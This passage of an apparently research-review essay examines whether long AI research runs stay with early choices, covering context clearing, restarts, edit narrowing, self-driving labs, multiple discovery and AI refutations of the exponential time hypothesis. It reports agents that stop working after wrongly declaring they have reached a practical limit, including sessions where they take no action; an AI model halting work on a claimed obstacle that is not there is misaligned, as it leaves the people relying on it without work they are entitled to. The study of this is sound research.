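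Adding agents increased variety only slightly. Chen, Tong and colleagues emphasize that the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. Multiplying by the number of agents gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, so the larger groups were no less varied overall.

*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) gives a more favorable account of discussion, reporting that more agents, longer exchanges and more varied personas each increased the diversity of ideas. The group-size result is compatible with a small rise in the total score. The persona result is harder to reconcile with the low score for experts from different fields, unless the effect depends on which roles the agents play and how the group combines their ideas.

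Keeping agents apart can't create variety that the model lacks. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, cites evidence that ideas from language models cluster in narrow regions and suggests that adding more agents may not solve the problem. Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute the lack of variety more to how agents interact. Both causes could have affected the team that used Anthropic's shared forum. Agents with the same preferences may agree before they communicate, and communication can then remove some of the differences that arose by chance.

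## Do long AI research runs stay with their early choices?

In some research runs, an agent revises the same piece of work hundreds of times over several days. An early choice could lose its influence over that many revisions, but it could also persist because each revision builds on the one before. Separate runs often stop improving at quite different levels, and a fresh start tends to help, but it is less clear that early choices cause these differences.

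### How a run carries its past forward

In most of these experiments, the agent works in a loop. It proposes a solution, usually a program, and an automatic grader runs the program and returns a score. The agent then revises the program and submits it again.

An agent's context and workspace can both preserve an early choice. The context, or conversation history, grows with every round and includes the agent's earlier reasoning and failed attempts. An argument for one method can affect proposals many hours later if it stays in the context. The workspace holds the files the agent has produced, such as the current program, notes and tests, and a working program is easier to adjust than to replace.

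The rule for accepting changes can have the same effect, even if the agent has no preference for its early choices. Suppose methods A and B both score 60 at first, but tuning can bring A to 80 and B to 95. An agent that keeps only improvements and tunes A to 80 first will then reject B, because B scores only 60 before tuning. It would have reached 95 if it had started by tuning B.

### Eight runs of one agent

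Cai and colleagues ran one agent eight times on a puzzle called p171. The agent had to write a program that visits 40 squares of a grid in a fixed order with as few actions as possible. Each run had a model budget of about $100 and typically took 80 hours. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The runs went long stretches without improving, and their scores stayed far apart even after much more computing. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long research tasks and also found that performance varied substantially between runs.

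On the similarity map for p171, the programs fell into five groups, and each run mostly stayed in one. Cai and colleagues call these groups "idea basins", by analogy with optimization methods that move step by step toward a nearby low point. The language model that compared the programs was not given their scores or the order in which the agent wrote them.

Separate runs can get stuck on the same weak approach. On AHC014, a contest problem about completing rectangles on a grid of dots, the final scores ranged from 7.8 to 59.8. The two best runs were in one region of the map and all the others were in another, so most runs had settled on the weaker of two approaches.

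Cai and colleagues suspect that runs differ most when a task is at the limit of the agent's ability. They tested three smaller models on logic puzzles of adjustable difficulty. Scores varied little when the puzzles were very easy or very hard, and most when a model did about half as well as a specialized solver. They see this as a sign that runs explore different ideas, but chance alone could produce the same pattern. If each run either succeeds or fails completely, the standard deviation of the scores is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when the success rate p is 0.5. The result is more useful as a warning about choosing tasks, since twenty runs may agree only because the task was too easy or too hard.

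### Clearing the context

If a run's own history holds it back, removing part of that history should help. Cai and colleagues tested a procedure they call fork-and-flush. It begins with four short runs and continues the best one. When one-third and two-thirds of the budget have been used, it makes four copies of the workspace and gives each to an agent with an empty context. Each agent works for about 6 percent of the budget, and then only the highest-scoring copy continues.

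They tested the procedure on 13 tasks and scaled each task's scores from 0 (the worst run) to 1 (the best). With equal budgets, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single uninterrupted run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs. Fork-and-flush had the highest average on every task except LWE-rec, a code-breaking task where uninterrupted runs did best.

On 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues also tested branching and clearing the context separately. The table shows the average over these tasks and the scores for five of them.

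| | Uninterrupted | Context cleared | Branches | Branches with context cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tasks | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| AHC014 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 57.5 |
| p150 | 123.5 | 160.8 | 128.6 | 129.7 |
| p171 | 84.3 | 79.7 | 86.7 | 92.8 |
| Polyomino packing | 88.6 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| LWE-rec | 155.3 | 148.4 | 147.0 | 144.6 |

Branching has a built-in advantage over clearing the context, because the best of four attempts is usually better than a single attempt. Clearing the context on its own raised the average score on six tasks and lowered it on five. The maps showed clear regions for AHC014, p150, p171 and polyomino packing (fitting irregular pieces into a small rectangle). On p150, runs with a cleared context did far better than runs under any other method. On the other three, they did slightly worse than uninterrupted runs, but the differences were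 small enough to be due to chance.

Clearing the context probably works best with branching, because a single fresh agent may not start with a good idea. In one polyomino run, three of the four fresh agents kept almost the same program. The fourth switched to a very different approach, and the run ended at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for uninterrupted runs. If each fresh agent has a one in four chance of switching, at least one of four will do so 68 percent of the time. The three agents that kept the program could not see the earlier conversation, so either the files or the model's own tendencies led them to keep it.

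### Keeping only the best solution

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed more of the history. At each restart, they discarded the context and everything in the workspace except the best program so far. Their agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Cai and colleagues did not use.

Their most informative test started from runs that had stopped improving on AHC014. They continued each run in two ways, keeping either everything or only the best program, and each agent made 30 more proposals. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the improvement over three repeats, and the cost of each repeat.

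| Setup | Gain from continuing | Gain from restarting | Cost of continuing | Cost of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% ± 0.2 | 4.5% ± 2.1 | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% ± 1.5 | 7.0% ± 3.3 | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% ± 1.3 | 9.2% ± 6.9 | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Both options start from the same best program, so a better starting point can't explain the difference. With a single agent, having more branches to choose from can't explain it either. But there were only three repeats, and none of the three differences would be statistically significant on its own. All three are in the same direction, but they come from a single task.

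Tan and colleagues also found that the agents' edits shrank over time. On AHC014, typical edits began at around 100 lines, and by the fourth dollar of spending a single agent was changing only a few. In the restart experiments, fresh agents and continuing agents worked from the same best program. Over the first ten proposals, the median edit was 40 lines for fresh agents and 6 for continuing ones, which suggests that edits don't shrink simply because a good program needs only small corrections. The fresh agents' edits later shrank as well.

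Some agents stopped trying. In a task to speed up a program on a simulated processor, 532 of 763 turns by single agents produced no new program, almost always because the agent said it could go no further. One agent wrote "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration" when its program took 1,710 processor cycles. It later reached 1,644, and a team that restarted periodically reached 1,077.

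An agent's decision to stop can persist for as long as it continues the same conversation. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of the CORAL system that made its last improvement after using less than a quarter of its budget. In 98 percent of the final 1,500 sessions, the agents took no action. CORAL restarted them several times but resumed their old conversations, so they mostly repeated the decision to stop.

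One restart on the processor task resembles the example of methods A and B. The team's best program so far took 1,201 cycles, and a fresh agent tried a new way of reading the data. The agent's first version took 1,409 cycles, so a strict rule against slower programs would have ended the attempt. The agent kept working on it, borrowed a trick from another agent's program and got it down to 1,136 cycles.

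### Narrowing toward familiar changes

A run can also narrow for reasons that have little to do with how it began. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, studied loops in which a model edits code for training or prompting a language model and keeps the edits that raise a score. Over 500 rounds, the edits still differed in wording and changed different lines, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 percent on all four tasks. On one task, the entropy over nine kinds of change (using natural logarithms) fell from 1.76 at round 30 to 1.18 at round 300, which is equivalent to going from about 5.8 equally common kinds to 3.3.

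On another task, 74 percent of accepted edits by round 200 adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer's settings. A simple program that inspected the code directly measured a late-stage share of 71 percent, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's labels.

He et al. attribute the narrowing to the model's preferences and the rule for accepting edits. Suppose 40 percent of proposals adjust the learning rate and 30 percent of those raise the score, while 20 percent change the network's structure and 10 percent of those raise the score. Accepted learning-rate edits will then outnumber accepted structural edits six to one. The model also reads a history of accepted edits, which may tilt its later proposals further. This process could lead separate runs to the same few kinds of change whatever they tried first, which would be convergence without path dependence.

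When He and colleagues added randomness by raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, the average final entropy rose only from 1.18 to 1.24. It reached 1.71 when they favored rare kinds of change, rejected near-repeats and occasionally undid edits that failed a separate test. Runs with these measures achieved 98 percent of the usual improvement in the score, so the agents didn't need to narrow to do well on the tasks. The narrowing also doesn't seem to correct itself with time, since the entropy fell to 0.94 in a single run of 1,000 rounds without these measures.

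Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent for ten weeks and about 100 experiments as it designed an image-recognition network. The first change the agent kept accounted for 80 percent of the total gain on the first data set. In the later phases, every proposal extended the current best design, and the agent never returned to a design it had discarded. Near the end, it adopted a simplified form of attention and then tried five variations on it, all of which failed. In its notes from this period, the agent called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation.

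Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the workflow, which allowed only one current design and discarded any change that didn't improve it. They blame the agent itself for retreating to small changes after a bold idea failed. This division is their judgment, because they had only one run and no human researcher working on the same problem. A person following the same rules might have behaved similarly.

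The agent carried early training settings from a small data set to a larger one, where several of them hurt performance. It reversed those after the researchers told it to retune. They had persisted because nothing prompted the agent to check them, and a few experiments were enough to remove their effect.

### Other explanations for the plateaus

Long contexts may make a model work worse whatever they contain. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents slowed down as their sessions grew, so several short sessions could beat one long session on the same budget. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues used agents that never keep a conversation. The researchers saved the state of a run and continued it under different conditions, three times each. In one condition, the agents could also read the full record of past experiments and the other agents' current programs. On the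 processor task, this reduced further progress by 43 percent from one saved state and 17 percent from another. The agents had no earlier conversation to hold them to an idea, so extra reading can apparently reduce progress by itself, though the record could also have steered them toward ideas that others had already tried.

In the runs that Cai and colleagues mapped, the software regularly replaced the agents' old conversation with a summary, yet the runs still stayed in their regions. This suggests that the length of the context doesn't fully explain why runs stay with their early choices, though a summary can also preserve an early idea. A decline in an agent's work wouldn't rule out path dependence either, because if the agent stops making large changes after a few hours, its run will stay wherever the early choices took it.

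A better test is whether differences between runs fade. Zhang and colleagues didn't set out to measure this, but they ran four systems three times each on the processor task. In two of the systems, agents kept or inherited earlier conversations, and in the other two, every agent started fresh. The table gives the standard deviation between runs, in processor cycles.

| System | Conversations carried over | After a quarter of the budget | At the end | Final average |
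|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Yes | 102 | 134 | 1,350 |
| SwarmResearch | Yes | 186 | 134 | 1,276 |
| EvoX | No | 112 | 4 | 1,343 |
| Stateless Language Agents | No | 19 | 9 | 1,112 |

The EvoX runs' scores differed about as much as the CORAL runs' scores early on, but were almost the same by the end. We would expect this if conversations preserve the effects of early accidents. The EvoX runs converged on a rather poor score, so the small spread doesn't just reflect better performance. But each system had only three runs, and the systems differ in many other ways, such as how they choose the next experiment. The scores also don't show whether the final programs were alike.

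A flat map can also make groups look further apart than they are. When Cai and colleagues redrew the polyomino map with a method less prone to this distortion, the boundaries were less sharp, but 99 percent of the programs from uninterrupted runs stayed in the same group. The mapping also does not always produce separate regions, since the groups on the scheduling map overlapped.

Small edits could also keep a run in one region, even if its first idea had no particular influence on later ones. If the typical distance between one program and the next is one unit, fifty steps of that size in random directions would typically take a run about seven units (√50) from its start. The fresh agent's switch in the polyomino run covered 43 units on one map and only 10 on the other. A run that takes only small steps would almost never move 43 units by chance, but it would sometimes move 10.

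Higher scores after a restart don't show that the first idea caused the plateau. Tan and colleagues always kept the best program, including any early idea it contained, and scores still rose. In at least one AHC014 run by Cai and colleagues, the fresh agents all stayed close to the old program, but the run finished with a higher score than the uninterrupted ones. These gains must have come from something other than abandoning the original approach.

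Cai and colleagues also told two of the four fresh agents in each round to choose a different approach from the current one. If the current approach were the main obstacle, these two agents should have won more often than the other two. They won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. A new approach may need more time than each agent had, so the result doesn't rule out the early idea as the main obstacle. None of these experiments replaced the early idea while keeping the rest of the run the same.

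### Repeated searches in automated laboratories

The effects of early accidents faded in one automated laboratory. In *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024) ran four copies of a program that designs heat-tolerant enzymes. The program uses Bayesian optimization, not a language model. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses the next experiments by their predicted quality and how uncertain the prediction is. In each of 20 rounds, every copy picked three of 1,352 possible enzymes for a robotic laboratory to make and test.

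All four copies began with the same six natural enzymes, but measurement noise gave them slightly different data, so they chose different enzymes in the first round and their searches diverged. For a time, some copies' predictions about the full set of enzymes were negatively correlated. One copy found highly stable enzymes by round 7, while another needed 17 rounds. Yet all four ended in the same region, with enzymes at least 12 °C more stable than the ones they started from.

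Each copy found a different best enzyme, so the copies agreed on a region but not on an exact design. Rapp and colleagues believe this region contains the best of the 1,352 enzymes, because all four searches ended there and a model fitted to the combined data rates similar enzymes highly. But the combined data come from the same four searches, so both kinds of evidence would miss a region that all four copies neglected.

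Two errors happened to test whether a false result could trap a search. In round 5 of one copy and round 10 of another, the laboratory recorded a stability value for an enzyme that didn't work. Rapp and colleagues deliberately left the errors in the data, and both copies still reached the common region.

The search method may explain why these runs recovered when many language-model runs did not. The program adds to the score of uncertain options, which makes it more likely to test enzymes unlike those it has already tested. It also chooses from a fixed list, which an agent that writes programs doesn't have. The usual loop also doesn't reward such an agent for trying the options it knows least about.

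Bayesian optimization can still get stuck. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix red, yellow and blue dyes with water to match three target colors, as measured by how much light each mixture absorbed. For each target, they ran one search with Bayesian optimization and one with Claude Opus 5. The Bayesian searches began with 12 random mixtures and then chose 36 more. They matched two targets, after 21 and 34 mixtures, but the third search settled on a narrow range of red mixtures and missed its target. Claude matched all three, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. An unlucky starting sample may have misled the third Bayesian search, or that color may have been harder for the method, and one attempt per target is too few to tell.

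Neither laboratory study repeated a search for the same target from deliberately different starting samples. With a language model, the experimenters would probably have to choose the starting samples themselves. Claude began all three searches with the same five mixtures, even though it didn't know that the task involved color: equal parts of the four liquids, then each liquid by itself. More searches with the same instructions would probably begin that way too, so they would be of little use for studying the effect of a different start.

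## Do independent searches make the same discoveries?

The four searches for heat-tolerant enzymes reached the same region by different routes. Human scientists have often made the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out natural selection. AI systems have begun to produce such coincidences too, but readers can easily mistake these for evidence that separate searches converge.

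### Discoveries with several discoverers

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made separately. They argued that once a culture has the knowledge an invention requires, somebody is likely to make it. Merton (1961) examined 264 cases in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, and believed that many discoveries credited to one person would have had several discoverers if the others hadn't stopped work when they saw the answer in print.

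Price pointed out in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance could produce similar numbers. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples, the number of hands on an apple roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one.

| Discoverers, or hands on one apple | Merton's cases | Apples expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 368 |
| 1 | Unknown | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
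| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The model closely matches the record up to four discoverers, even though no apple in it is guaranteed to be picked and more than a third never are. A long list of multiple discoveries is therefore compatible with scientists missing many things they could have found. The model proves little by itself, because nobody knows how many possible discoveries were missed or made only once, but it shows why such a list can't settle the question.

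Such lists also depend on what counts as the same discovery. In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery*, Kuhn (1959) studied twelve scientists often credited with discovering that energy is conserved. He concluded that they had found different pieces of the idea, which looked like one discovery only in hindsight.

### Did science have to turn out this way?

Philosophers have argued about a broader version of this question. In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) asked whether any successful investigation of a subject would have to reach the results that scientists reached, or equivalent ones. Inevitabilists say it would, while contingentists say that a different science could have been just as successful.

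The best argument for inevitability is that researchers who start from different ideas still have to fit the same facts. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg built a theory of the atom from tables of observable quantities. A few months later Erwin Schrödinger built one from waves. The theories used different mathematics and looked unrelated, but Schrödinger soon showed that they were essentially equivalent. If the result had depended on the starting point, the two men should have arrived at different physics.

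The same theory supplies the best argument for contingency. In 1927 Louis de Broglie proposed a version of quantum mechanics in which waves guide particles that always have definite positions. Most physicists ignored it until David Bohm developed it in 1952. This version makes the same predictions as the standard theory but describes the world very differently. Cushing (1994), in *Quantum Mechanics: Historical Contingency and the Copenhagen Hegemony*, argued that it could have become the standard theory if events in the late 1920s had gone slightly differently.

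An inevitabilist can reply that the two versions share an equation and all their predictions, so they are the same result. Whether they count as the same then depends on the level of agreement required, as it does for research runs. Contingentists such as Andrew Pickering make the bolder claim that physics could have succeeded without quarks. Inevitabilists tell them to produce the alternative or drop the claim. In a chapter of *Science as It Could Have Been* (2015), coedited with Emiliano Trizio and Pickering, Léna Soler considers this demand unfair. Thousands of people spent decades and large budgets building actual physics, and nobody will pay for a second attempt. Agents can repeat a small project cheaply, so producing some alternatives is at least possible for such projects.

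### Two refutations in one month

The most striking coincidence involving AI concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether *n* on/off switches can be set to obey a list of rules that each involve at most three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. If c were 0.1, every 100 extra switches would multiply the minimum number of steps by about 1,000.

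Models at OpenAI and Anthropic both proved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) false in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, without human input. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) dates the first version of OpenAI's paper to October 17. OpenAI announced its result on October 26, and Anthropic posted its paper the next day. The October 16 date rests on Anthropic's own statement, but if it is right, the Claude model can't have learned the method from OpenAI's paper.

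Two discoveries made at random times in the 27 years since 1999 would fall within a month of each other less than 1 percent of the time. So the timing probably had a common cause, most likely that both companies' models became good enough at about the same time.

The agreement on the answer is no evidence of convergence. The hypothesis is either true or false, so any two searches that correctly settle it must agree. The running times are more informative. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same bound for both algorithms:

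2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is just enough to refute the hypothesis. Two unrelated methods could easily have produced different bounds, which is a reason to look at how each one works.

### How the algorithms work

OpenAI's paper contains two methods. Dias and Lima explain the method in the main text with a puzzle that has three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying gives the wrong total.

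The method adds a dial, T, that gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule. At T = 0 the puzzle is unchanged. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts, one with three solutions and the other with one, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the count is 5 − 2T. If we know the count and the slope at T = 1, we can extend the line back to T = 0 to get the true count, 5. The full method does this with curves and many switches, and gives a slightly weaker bound than the one above.

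OpenAI's second method, in an appendix, gives the stronger bound. It represents the rules as small tables of numbers linked in a network and combines the tables in stages.

Anthropic's algorithm also combines tables in a network. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how it rewrites the count as a sum of positive and negative terms, then chooses a cheap order of calculation for each term. A small identity shows what this rewriting involves:

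3 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 + (3 − 1) × (5 − 2)

Both sides equal 17, but the right side pairs the numbers differently and adds a correction. When large tables replace the single numbers, some pairings take far less computation than others. In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) uses a general form of this identity and notes that the simplest form appears in an appendix of Anthropic's paper.

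The algorithm then merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure. Each level squares the number of tables it can handle and, with the best construction in the paper, divides the exponent by √2. Four levels increase the number of tables from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536, and divide the exponent by 4. This factor is the square root of log₂ 65,536, which is why Anthropic's bound contains a square root.

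| | OpenAI, main text | OpenAI, appendix | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main step | Change the problem until it splits, then extrapolate back | Combine tables in stages | Rewrite as a signed sum, with an order for each term |
| Exponent, up to a constant | n (log log n)² / √log n | n log log n / √log n | n log log n / √log n |
| Size needed to beat the best older algorithms | At least 2^(10.9 billion) variables | About 2^(44 billion) clauses | About 2^33,858 clauses |

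A clause is one rule. The last two figures are Majdoddin's estimates for problems with as many clauses as variables. The bounds match, but their hidden constants differ hugely. No computer could hold a problem large enough for any of these methods to help.

### Was it the same idea?

Fischer thinks the two refutations are conceptually similar, since both break a count into parts and choose an efficient order for each. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) also connects them, but it cites Fischer for the link, so it isn't independent support. The comparison fits OpenAI's appendix much better than its main text, where the central step is extrapolation.

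The methods differ enough in their details that mathematical limits on one don't apply to another. Dias and Lima prove that one form of OpenAI's main method can't get below about 2^(c√n) steps on typical random problems, but this limit doesn't cover the method in the appendix. Majdoddin proves a limit on a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's and excludes OpenAI's. The two companies' models therefore reached the same verdict and growth rate, and arguably the same general idea, but through different designs. OpenAI's paper also contains two routes to the result, which is evidence that the result doesn't require a particular one.

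The bounds match partly because Anthropic and OpenAI both used sparsification, a standard procedure for replacing a formula with many simpler ones. Majdoddin traces the log log n factor in Anthropic's bound to this procedure.

Some of the remaining ideas were also already in the literature. Anthropic's reference list includes a paper by Austrin, Kaski and Kubjas on the cost of combining tables in one fixed order. Fischer says they had proved that no single order could speed up a related counting problem, which makes mixed orders an obvious thing to try. Brand, Kaski and Wang had recently defined a way to measure the cost of mixed orders, hoping to use it to prove that the related problem was hard, but Fischer's paper shows that the problem is easier than they expected.

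Fischer's result, which came from a long conversation with an OpenAI model and was then refined by a Claude model, also mixes orders of calculation. But it came after both refutations and may have drawn on them, so it doesn't count as a third independent example of the idea. The same applies to the simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali that Computational Complexity reports. These appeared within days of the announcements and give a weaker bound so that the argument is easier to follow. They suggest that people can readily understand the idea, but are little evidence of whether people would have found it.

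No human team made the discovery in 27 years, so the case only compares two AI searches with each other. The two companies' agents also analyzed the immigration data more like each other than like human teams, so their models are better treated as closely related than as independent.

### What people did next

The refutations gave human researchers two new tasks at the same time. One was to find out how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm helps. Majdoddin, who worked with Claude models, and another researcher, Tulsyan, did this separately, in notes dated a day apart. Both calculated the same threshold, 2^33,858 clauses, for the algorithm as written with one clause per variable. They then tried to lower that figure, a more open-ended task, and their results were far apart. Tulsyan reached 2^7,163 by adjusting the algorithm's settings, and 2^1,161 with some steps that lacked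 proof. Majdoddin reached 2^417.

The other task was to choose an assumption to replace the old hypothesis, which researchers had used to argue that hundreds of other problems were hard. Brunner and colleagues list several researchers who proposed that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. One of them, Manurangsi, posted this proposal one day after OpenAI's announcement, under a different name from the one the others used. Brunner and colleagues then proved it equivalent to a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt had published in 1990.

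The new algorithm left little room for a different answer, although this looks like a multiple discovery of the sort Merton collected. Its exponent is smaller than n but larger than n^0.99 once n is big enough, so the proposal is close to the strongest simple statement not yet refuted. Even so, not everyone chose it. Li proposed a family of assumptions that specify how many logarithms an algorithm could save, and Szeider added a separate one about finding groups of connected points in a network. A new assumption has to be useful as well as plausible, and researchers can reasonably disagree about what to use it for.

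### Google's AI co-scientist

A coincidence from 2025 bears more directly on whether AI and human teams think alike. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents, running on Google's Gemini 2.0, that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London gave the system a problem they had already solved but not yet published.

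The problem concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and certain stretches of DNA that use phages to spread between bacteria. These stretches encode their own protein shells but need a phage's tail to get into a new cell. Penadés wanted to know how identical stretches had ended up in very different species. In two days the system produced five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that the shells can attach to tails from many kinds of phage, each suited to different bacteria. The team had reached the same conclusion after years of work.

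The system hadn't seen the unpublished result, but it had a good deal of help from the researchers, who supplied a short document with the question, some background and references. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the material included the team's own 2023 paper, which had already established that the shells use phage tails, so only the last step was missing. In 2023 the team had believed that the shells could take tails only from phages in the same cell, but it later found that they could also pick up loose tails outside it. *New Scientist* suggested that the system might have found the answer by overlooking the supposed restriction that had held the researchers back. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately and the system had put them together.

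The wording of the question also mattered. The team wrote it after learning the answer, so it left out the less useful questions they could have asked in the preceding years. The system took the same next step as the team from a well-chosen starting point, but this doesn't show that it would have chosen that starting point or that the step was difficult. Other phage biologists could have tried to answer the question from the same document. If most of them had also ranked tails first, the match would reflect the document more than any likeness between the system and Penadés's team.

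Penadés also said that the system's other four hypotheses were sensible, and that one of them was an idea his team had never considered. That hypothesis attracted much less attention than the one that matched the team's own.

### The lung cancer drug

The weakest of the three cases is the Virtual Biotech's proposal for an antibody-drug conjugate against B7-H3, which Merck reportedly matched some months later. The Stanford Daily describes the Virtual Biotech, which is James Zou's project, as thousands of agents that look for drug targets and design molecules and clinical studies under a "Chief Scientist Officer" agent.

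The general idea is much older than either proposal. The Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo began testing an antibody-drug conjugate against B7-H3, now called ifinatamab deruxtecan, in patients in 2019. By September 2023 it had reported that the drug shrank tumors in some patients with small-cell lung cancer, and in October 2023 Merck agreed to develop the drug with Daiichi Sankyo. Zou built the Virtual Biotech after the Virtual Lab, whose preprint appeared in 2024, so Merck was already developing a drug of this type when the system made its proposal. A recent language model's training data would almost certainly have included reports about the drug.

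The newspaper may be referring to something narrower, such as a particular group of patients or a new molecule, but it gives no dates that would help identify it. Comparing the details would be more informative, because the antibody, the drug and the chemical linker that joins them can all vary. The American company MacroGenics also developed a conjugate against B7-H3. The drug in its conjugate damages DNA directly, while Daiichi Sankyo's blocks an enzyme that cells need to copy DNA. The two human teams shared the target and the type of treatment but made different molecules.

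A system that makes many proposals will also match some company's plans by luck. Suppose there are 2,000 plausible pairs of target and drug type, the system proposes 200 of them, and companies start work on 100 over the following year. Even if both choose at random, we should expect 200 × 100 / 2,000 = 10 matches. The Stanford Daily reports one match and doesn't mention how many proposals the system made.

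## How can an experiment test for path dependence?

To separate path dependence from ordinary variation between runs, an experiment has to replace an early choice and keep everything else the same. Human teams could take part too.

A larger version of the school example would make a suitable task. Suppose the organizers hold simulated records from 600 schools, some of which moved to later lessons. Each team has 1,000 points to spend on data. It decides which schools, years and measures to buy, how to compare them and which test to use. It then reports whether later lessons raise grades. One early choice is whether to compare different schools in the same year or to follow the same schools before and after they changed their hours. Teams should be able to return data for a full refund, because otherwise they could run out of points and be unable to change their first choice.

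A pilot should check how much the runs differ. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran an agent eight times on each of 150 software bugs. The agent fixed 77 bugs in all eight runs, 28 in none, and only 21 in two to six runs. Most of the bugs would therefore have been of little use for studying why one run succeeds and another fails.

### Repeated runs from one start

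The organizers begin by running the agent 100 times with the same prompt, files, model version and settings, and no contact between runs. This measures how often each design occurs, but not when the runs diverged. If half of them follow schools over time and half compare different schools, each run may have fixed its design in its first plan or switched several times. Even if all 100 end with the same design, that may be because they all took the same first steps.

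The text of the runs won't show when they separated in any useful sense. Identical runs of coding agents typically differ within the first few tokens, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), and many such differences may have no effect on the outcome. For *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), researchers removed all randomness from a committee of language models and then slightly altered single replies. In 15 discussions where this changed the wording at a point where two tokens were almost equally likely, the later text also differed, but only three ended with a different decision. (The researchers selected these cases, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens.)

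In biology, *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* distinguishes between different outcomes that arise from the same state and outcomes that depend on the preceding state. Repeated runs from one starting point can measure only the first kind.

### Saved states

Next, the organizers save 20 of the runs at several points, perhaps at 10, 30 and 60 percent of the computing budget, and continue the run from each saved state four times. Fixed points are safer than waiting for a run to stop improving. When Cai and colleagues tried a similar rule in development, 15 of 25 runs used up their budgets without triggering it.

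Scientists who study evolution use the same method, restarting a population from an earlier point to find out when an outcome became likely. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) recommends using a limited number of starting points for long histories, a new random seed for every replay, and the same total length for all runs, including the history before the restart. A research run saved at 30 percent of its budget should therefore get the remaining 70 percent.

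A saved state has to include everything that could affect the rest of the run. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a task in which part of an agent's progress was in a database outside the project's code folder. Fresh agents solved it in four of five attempts when given a copy of the whole machine, and in none of five when given only the code changes. The saved conversation also has to match the saved files. The system in *SPROUT* (2026) saves both after every turn and gives each continuation its own copy of the disk, so that continuations can't alter one another's files.

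The organizers also have to check that restarting changes nothing by itself. With randomness switched off, a restored run should repeat the original exactly. All 16 unaltered restarts in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* did so, and *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot control, requires the same check before researchers interpret any continuation. Hosted models rarely allow an exact match, so it is more practical to check that continuations from the beginning have the same spread of outcomes as fresh runs. Shen and colleagues made this comparison for five runs and found no significant difference in any of them. They rebuilt their saved states by repeating every recorded command, which worked for only 70 of 94 runs because the others printed values that changed each time. Saving the disk directly would avoid that loss.

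### How much is already fixed?

Let Y be a number that describes the final design, such as the percentage of points spent on exam scores. Let S_t be the complete state at step t, and E[Y | S_t] the average of Y over all the ways that state could continue. The share of the final variance that step t has fixed is

Var(E[Y | S_t]) / Var(Y)

This works because total variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | S_t]) + E[Var(Y | S_t)]

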